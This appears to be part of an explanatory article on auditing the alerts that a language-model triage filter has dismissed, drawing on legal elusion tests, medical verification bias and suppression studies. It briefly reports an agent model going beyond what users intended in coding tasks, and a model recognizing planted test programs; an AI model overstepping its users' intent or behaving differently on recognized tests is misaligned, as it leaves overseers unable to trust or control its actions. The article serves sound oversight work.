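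A new agent model can also change how many dangers get past the filter. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. If agents overreach twice as often and the filter's recall stays the same, twice as many harmful actions will get past it. Recall may change too, since a new model may overreach in ways that the filter's tests didn't include.

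## How to audit the alerts a filter has dismissed

A new model can change how many dangers a filter misses, so a team has to keep measuring recall for as long as it uses the filter. The team can't measure recall from the alerts people read alone, because every danger the filter misses is among the alerts it dismissed.

### Verification bias

Reading the alerts a filter kept lets an auditor estimate its precision, but precision can be high when recall is very low. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident. They stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, so their results would have looked good to anyone who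 read only the retrieved documents.

Judging a test mainly by the cases it flagged is an error that medical researchers call verification bias. It arises because people who test negative rarely get the definitive test, which may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone (*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains this for screening trials). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognized.

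*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example. A scan flags 100 of 500 patients as possibly having cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, so its recall appears to be 91%.

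Begg and Greenes devised the usual correction, which scales the results from the checked patients in each group up to the group's full size. If 50 of the 75 flagged patients who were checked have cancer, about 67 of all 100 flagged patients do. If 5 of the 40 patients with normal scans who were checked have cancer, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans do. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

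The correction assumes that nothing except the scan's result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they had symptoms, those patients were probably more likely to have cancer than the other 360, and 57% is too low. A security team has the same problem if it rechecks only the dismissals that somebody complained about. But the team can avoid this by rechecking a random sample of dismissals, whereas doctors can't easily choose patients for biopsies at random.

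### Elusion tests

Lawyers use an elusion test to audit discarded documents. In a US lawsuit, a company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for relevant ones, and search terms or software discard most of them unread. The company then reviews a random sample of the discarded emails. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be relevant. For a triage filter, it is the share of sampled dismissals that are wrong.

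In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro ruled on one such test in July 2023. The company Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents and discarded 590,706. It reviewed 2,397 of the discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro gives 2% as an example of a rate below which the two sides might agree to stop searching. But the discarded pile had since grown to 662,502 documents, and at a rate of 0.08% he estimated that about 530 of them were relevant, nearly ten times as many as the company had just handed over. The estimate is very rough because the sample contained only two relevant documents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

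A 2% limit on the elusion rate, the share of dismissed alerts that are real, would be useless to most security teams. If 1% of alerts are real, a filter that dismisses every alert has an elusion rate of 1% and meets the limit.

The other side then proposed one more search term, which returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. A random sample of that size had about an 89% chance of containing none of the 28, though Favro took their absence as a reason to doubt the elusion test. The sample was good enough to show that hundreds of documents might be missing, but it was a poor way to find them.

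Gilbert (2018) ordered a more thorough audit in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, one that also tests the human reviewers. An expert reads 500 documents that the search marked as relevant, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that software discarded unread. The company mixes the documents, and the expert doesn't know which pile each one came from. Multiplying the relevant share of each sample by the size of its pile estimates how many relevant documents the pile contains.

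A security team could do the same with its alerts. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 1,200 alerts as real and rejected 2,000, while the filter has dismissed 10,000. An expert rechecks 500 of the confirmed alerts and agrees with 475, which implies that 1,140 of the 1,200 are real dangers. The expert also finds 10 real dangers among 500 rejected alerts and 4 among 2,000 dismissed ones, which implies that the reviewers missed 40 and the filter missed 20. The team has therefore caught an estimated 1,140 of 1,200 real dangers, a recall of 95%. In this example, the team would gain more from helping its reviewers than from improving the filter.

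Gilbert's order sets no minimum recall. It describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the decision also depends on which documents the search missed. If the discarded documents still include a substantial number of important ones that don't duplicate others, the review continues. A security team will usually need much higher recall, but it should also consider what the filter missed, because one new way to break in matters more than three more reports of a known bug.

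### When an audit finds nothing

If a filter makes few mistakes, an audit sample may well contain none of them. Suppose a share q of the dismissals are wrong. The chance that n random dismissals include no wrong ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. A team can rule out any q that would make this chance less than 5%, so the upper limit is the q for which

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper limit is about 3/n. If a sample of 600 dismissals contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of all dismissals are wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications.

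The rule assumes that auditors recognize every danger in the sample. If they recognize only a share a, each check finds a danger with probability qa instead of q, and the limit becomes 3/(na). In studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers' recall ranged from about 25% to 80%, with an average of 59% in one study. Those reviewers were reading legal documents, so the figures may not apply to security experts. If auditors catch 60% of dangers, finding none in a sample of 600 shows only that fewer than 0.83% of dismissals are wrong.

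Dividing by a doesn't correct for dangers that the auditors never recognize. If they would all accept the misleading check in the Android audio driver, they could read every dismissal and still miss that bug. Auditors can also mistake harmless alerts for real ones. If they do this for one in 100 harmless alerts, a sample of 600 will produce about six false finds, so someone should confirm each find, if possible by triggering the error.

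An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the share of dismissals that are wrong. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the limit in later decisions as a precaution can backfire. Suppose auditors find no wrong dismissals among 300 by one filter and none among 3,000 by another, which gives limits of 1% and 0.1%. A team that used those limits in a cost calculation would conclude that the first filter misses ten times as many dangers, when the only known difference is how many alerts the auditors read.

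The paper recommends starting with an estimate based on what is already known, such as the filter's recall in earlier tests, and revising it with the audit results. A supposedly neutral starting assumption also has to be chosen, and the choice affects the estimate. If an audit samples 600 of 10,000 dismissals and finds no missed dangers, two standard neutral assumptions give estimates of about 17 and 8 missed dangers.

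### Two filters with 10,000 dismissals each

The number of dismissed alerts a team needs to check depends heavily on how many real dangers the filter has kept. Suppose two filters have each dismissed 10,000 alerts, and each team wants to show that recall is at least 95%.

The first filter kept 950 real dangers. For its recall to be at least 95%, it can have missed at most 50, which is 0.5% of the alerts it dismissed. By the rule of three, checking about 600 dismissed alerts and finding no real dangers is enough to support that limit, since 3/600 is 0.5%. At $20 per check, the audit costs $12,000.

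The second filter kept only 19 real dangers, so it is allowed at most one miss, and the audit has to rule out two or more among 10,000 dismissals. The 3/n rule would require 15,000 checks, more than there are dismissals, because it is meant for samples that are a small part of the pile. If the filter missed two dangers and auditors check a share f of the dismissals, the chance that both are in the unchecked part is about (1 − f)². That falls to 5% when f is 78%, so the team needs to check about 7,800 dismissals, at a cost of $156,000, and find no dangers.

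| | 950 dangers kept | 19 dangers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangers the filter can have missed | 50 | 1 |
| Checks needed if auditors catch every danger | 600 | 7,800 |
| Checks needed if they catch 80% | 750 | 9,700 |
| Checks needed if they catch 60% | 1,000 | Not possible, even with all 10,000 |

If the filter has missed two dangers and auditors overlook 40% of dangers, they have a 16% chance of overlooking both even when they read every dismissed alert. No random sample can then give 95% confidence of finding at least one.

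These figures also hold only if auditors find no dangers in the sample. If they find one among the first filter's dismissals, the team needs about 950 checks in total, with no second find, to show 95% recall. For the second filter, finding one danger in 600 checks raises the estimated number of missed dangers from zero to about 17 and lowers the estimated recall from 100% to 53%.

Cronin and Vickers describe a 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected recall of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and none of those with a negative test turned out to have the disease. If one had, the corrected recall would have fallen to 70%. The correction removes the bias, but it can't make up for having so few cases.

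### Checking doubtful dismissals more often

A team can learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating on dismissals that are more likely to be wrong, such as alerts on which repeated runs disagreed or whose scores were just below the threshold. The team then has to correct for having chosen these alerts more often. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each find by the probability that the alert would be included in the sample. Gilbert's order does essentially this when it scales the finds in each sample up to the size of the pile.

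Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 dismissals are doubtful and the other 9,000 are confident. The team checks a random 300 from each group, which is 30% of the doubtful dismissals and one in 30 of the confident ones. Each danger found therefore represents about 3.3 missed dangers in the doubtful group, or 30 in the confident group. If the team finds five dangers among the doubtful dismissals and none among the confident ones, it estimates that the filter missed about 17 in total.

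This can be more or less accurate than a plain random sample, depending on how the team divides its checks. Suppose the filter has missed 20 dangers, 16 of them among the doubtful dismissals. If the team spreads 600 checks evenly over all 10,000 dismissals, the estimate has a standard error of about 18. Splitting the checks 300 and 300 reduces the standard error to about 12. But checking 500 doubtful dismissals and 100 confident ones raises it to about 19, because each danger found among the confident dismissals then adds 90 to the estimate.

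Weighted sampling is better for finding dangers than for ruling them out. In this example, the evenly divided sample would find about five dangers on average, while a plain sample of 600 would find about one. But if neither sample contained any dangers, the upper bound on the number missed would be about 50 for the plain sample and about 90 for the weighted one. The weighted sample's bound is higher because only 300 of its checks cover the 9,000 confident dismissals, where all the missed dangers could be.

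The filter will make some mistakes confidently. A model that misunderstands a type of flaw may dismiss it in every run, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done with many of the weak hashing flaws in the OWASP Benchmark. The team should therefore also sample by type of alert and by how much harm a miss could do. It has to give every group some chance of selection, because the estimate would leave out all the dangers in any group it excluded.

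### Planting known dangers

When real dangers are rare, a security team can send known ones through its filter and count how many the filter dismisses. Airports test their screeners this way, since very few bags contain weapons. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. For code, the known dangers might be old vulnerabilities that the team puts back into a private copy of the program. For agents, they might be transcripts in which an agent does something harmful on instruction.

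The main advantage of planting dangers is that the number of tests needed doesn't depend on how rare real dangers are. If a filter keeps all of 59 planted dangers, that is enough to show recall above 95% on dangers of that kind. Showing the same thing by random sampling would take about 7,800 checks for the second filter in the table.

Planted dangers can't reveal a weakness that none of them tests. A filter that always dismisses weak encryption would pass a test made up of injection flaws. Old vulnerabilities may also be easier to spot than those still in the code, because somebody has already found them. And a model may recognize a planted case, as o4-mini often recognized programs from the Juliet suite. Random sampling avoids these problems because it uses alerts the filter actually dismissed, so a team whose dangers are rare needs both random samples and planted cases.

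A team can also estimate a, the share of dangers its auditors recognize, by planting known dangers among the alerts they read. If the auditors recognize 40 of 50 planted dangers, the estimate is 80%, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%.

### A second method and the overlap between two

A targeted search can find missed dangers much faster than random checks. In the Deal Genius case, 2,397 random checks turned up two relevant documents, while one additional search term turned up 28 relevant documents and no irrelevant ones. A security team could run a second method over everything the filter dismissed and have people read the alerts it flags.

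The second method should work differently from both the detector and the filter. Xiong and Zhang ran four conventional scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, and at least one of them flagged more than 92% of the harmless programs. Several scanners often raised the same false alarm, so another scanner would probably flag many of the correct dismissals again, and the team would learn little from its warnings. The team would learn more from a proof system like EVIDENT or from trying to trigger the bug. To find dangers that both the filter and the second method miss, the team will have to sample alerts that both dismissed.

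If both methods examine all the alerts independently, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of the total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the filter keeps 60 real dangers, a second method finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The filter caught 40 of the 50 dangers that the second method found, so its recall is about 80%. If its 60 finds are 80% of the total, there are 75 real dangers. In general, the estimate is

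total ≈ (first method's finds × second method's finds) / finds in common.

The two methods found 70 different dangers between them, so about five remain.

This estimate is too low when the methods tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose there are another 25 dangers that neither method can detect. The three counts and the estimate of 75 stay the same, but the true total is 100, so the filter's recall is 60% instead of 80%. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor choice for this calculation. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with incidents that employees had reported has the same weakness, because employees and the monitor may both overlook subtle incidents.

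The estimated total can also be too high. This happens when the second method does best on the dangers that the filter misses, because the two methods then catch few of the same dangers. Methods with opposite strengths are therefore unreliable for estimating how many dangers there are, even though combining them is an excellent way to find them.

### Running the code and waiting for attacks

Running the code can prove some dismissals wrong without anyone's judgment, as it did for most of the "not reachable" verdicts on asciinema. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite another case, from the medical records system OpenMRS. Static analysis had classified certain libraries as unused, but the project's own tests ran the vulnerable code behind 11 alerts about them. A team that already has automated tests can check dismissals this way with little extra effort every time the tests run.

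The comparison gives only a lower bound on the number of wrong dismissals, and it helps little with alerts about what a user wanted an agent to do.

Later events can expose other mistakes. When an attacker exploits a flaw, or an outside researcher reports one, the team can look up whether its filter had dismissed an alert about it. Mammography programs use cancers that appear between screenings in the same way. This check takes little work, and any mistakes it finds certainly mattered.

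But the evidence arrives late, sometimes years after the dismissal, and by then the team may have replaced the filter. It also includes only the dangers that somebody exploited or noticed. A month with no known incidents could mean the filter missed nothing, nobody attacked, or an attack succeeded undetected. A team should treat the count of these cases as a minimum too, and use each case to look for similar dismissals.

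### What auditors should see

Auditors should judge an alert before they read the model's explanation. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict and a plausible explanation missed far more of the mislabeled emails than analysts who saw neither. An auditor who first reads "the check on line 40 makes this safe" may confirm only that line 40 contains a check. If the filter made a mistake, the explanation can then help the auditor find out why.

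Even with the explanation hidden, auditors who know that the filter dismissed every alert in front of them will expect nearly all to be harmless. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Gilbert's order deals with this by mixing in documents that the search had marked as relevant. A security team can mix in kept alerts and planted dangers. This adds to the reading but makes a clean result more believable.

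Gilbert's order allows the expert to be someone who worked on the original review. A security team would do better to choose auditors who haven't seen the alerts before, and to have two of them review a few alerts separately. Their disagreements show which cases are hard, although agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

### Recording why each alert was dismissed

A correct dismissal can become wrong when the code changes. In the Android audio driver, the attack became possible only when a patch moved the safety check. A filter would have been right to dismiss a warning about it before the patch, but anyone relying on that dismissal afterwards would have missed a real bug.

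Programmers have long dismissed alerts by adding a comment to the code that silences the scanner. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,873 of these suppressions in ten Python projects and found that 50.8% no longer silenced any warning. In many cases the programmers had fixed the problem but left the comment in place.

A leftover suppression can do harm only after someone adds code that it covers. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid at least 184 additional warnings. Six of the 59 had hidden nothing before. One suppression at the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program and at least 264 lines away. On average, 231 days passed between the original suppression and the change whose warnings it hid, and in 36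 of the 59 cases different people made the two changes.

Most of these warnings were probably harmless. In the wider set of 46 projects, only 39 of 7,357 suppressions concerned security, while more than a third concerned coding conventions. The study therefore shows how old dismissals can hide new dangers, but not how often this happens.

The results also suggest that a triage filter should dismiss one alert about one version of the code at a time. It should never dismiss a whole file or type of alert because the last few examples were harmless. Suppressions that covered a whole file made up only about 6% of those in the current code but accounted for 34 of the 59 cases. Single-line suppressions made up more than half but accounted for only four cases.

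To decide when to reopen a dismissal, a team needs to know what the dismissal depended on, but people often don't record this. Hu and colleagues found that many code changes gave no reason for adding or removing a suppression, and only 11 of the 35 developers they wrote to replied. The reasons they could establish varied. False alarms accounted for 34% of the suppressed warnings. In another 27%, developers accepted the warning as correct but chose not to act on it, for example because the code was unfinished or the fix wasn't worth the effort. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java projects, also found that false alarms were only a minor share of suppressions.

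Each reason for dismissing an alert can stop being true in a different way. "The input can't exceed 16" depends on particular lines of code, "this feature is off" depends on a setting, and "nobody is exploiting this flaw" depends on attackers. If a record contains only "false alarm", nobody can tell which change should reopen the alert.

A language-model filter can write a much fuller record at little extra cost. It can store its verdict and reason, the model and prompt versions, the code it read, and each assumption it made, written so that software can check it. If someone later edits the lines that contain a safety check, the system can automatically reopen every dismissal that relied on that check. When an audit finds a mistaken dismissal, the team can search the records for others that relied on the same assumption.

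The stored reason may not be the real cause of the model's verdict, and it may omit an assumption behind that verdict. A change in a file the model didn't read could then make the dismissal wrong without reopening it. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools bring suppressed warnings back after a set time, which would catch some of these cases. A team could have dismissals of serious alerts expire sooner than dismissals of minor ones.

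A new model is another reason to reopen old dismissals. The team can run the new model on the dismissed alerts and have people read the ones it would keep. If the new model also dismisses an alert, that is only weak evidence that the old dismissal was right, since both models may make the same mistake.

### When a filter learns from its own dismissals

Teams may also be tempted to use stored dismissals as training material. Memoir, the filter by Guan and colleagues (August 2026), groups past false alarms by why they were harmless and turns each group into a general pattern. One pattern might be that a web framework automatically makes users' text safe to display. When a new alert arrives, Memoir retrieves up to five patterns and checks whether they apply before giving a verdict.

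If a wrong dismissal gets into such a memory, the filter may use it to justify dismissing similar dangers, so one mistake can be repeated in every similar case. Guan and colleagues compare three ways of handling new cases. With a fixed memory, the filter dismissed 79% of the false alarms and half of the real vulnerabilities. When it added new cases without checking them, it dismissed every false alarm and every real vulnerability. With a check on each update, it dismissed 87% of the false alarms and still half of the real vulnerabilities.

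The version that dismissed every alert had the highest F1 score for identifying false alarms, at 0.98. The fixed memory scored 0.87 and checked updates scored 0.92. A team that looked only at this score would have chosen the filter that missed every danger. However, it is unclear whether these figures are measurements, because the paper's discussion calls the comparison an "illustrative scenario" and describes what would follow "if the actual results show the same pattern". The test set also contained very few real vulnerabilities, which is another reason for caution.

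Guan and colleagues also tried Memoir on alerts from Tencent's software. With one scanner, it reduced false alarms from 149 to 8 and raised precision from 65% to 85%. They don't report recall, though Tencent's engineers had labeled all the alerts. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the number of real alerts remaining fell from about 277 to 45 with that scanner, and from about 22 to 13 with CodeQL. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that fewer false alarms and higher precision don't show that a filter keeps the real vulnerabilities.

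A safer design would add a dismissal to the filter's memory only after a person or a proof had confirmed it. The team would also have to keep audit samples out of the memory, because a filter that has learned the audited cases will do better on them than on new ones. When an audit overturns a dismissal, the team should remove every pattern built from that dismissal and reopen the alerts dismissed using those patterns.

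### Deciding when to switch the filter off

An audit is of little use unless the team decides beforehand what result would make it stop using the filter. A team that sets the limit after seeing a bad result will be tempted to explain the result away, especially if it has come to depend on the time the filter saves.

Suppose the team with 950 kept dangers checks 600 dismissals a month and switches the filter off if three or more turn out to be dangers. If the filter misses 10 dangers in every 10,000 dismissals, this rule will switch it off by mistake in about 2% of months. If it misses 100, the rule will switch it off in about 94% of months. At the limit of 50, the chance of a switch-off each month is a little over half, so a filter that misses slightly more than the limit could run for a month or two before the rule stops it.

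The same audit is much weaker for the team whose filter kept 19 dangers. If the filter missed another 19, its recall would be only 50%, yet a sample of 600 would contain none of the missed dangers in about 31% of months. Stopping at the first find would help, but planted dangers would be a better trigger, because a filter with 50% recall would miss about ten of every 20 and the team would notice immediately.

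Some mistakes should also be enough to stop the filter even if they happen only once. If the filter dismissed an alert about an ongoing attack, the team should find out why before letting it dismiss similar alerts.

The team must also be able to switch the filter off. Reviewing ten thousand alerts at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, more than one person can work in a year. A team without that much time will probably leave a bad filter running. It could instead stop dismissals only for the types of alert that failed the audit, or let the model rank all the alerts without dismissing any. The team should test whichever fallback it chooses before a serious miss occurs, to check that it has enough people to handle the queue.
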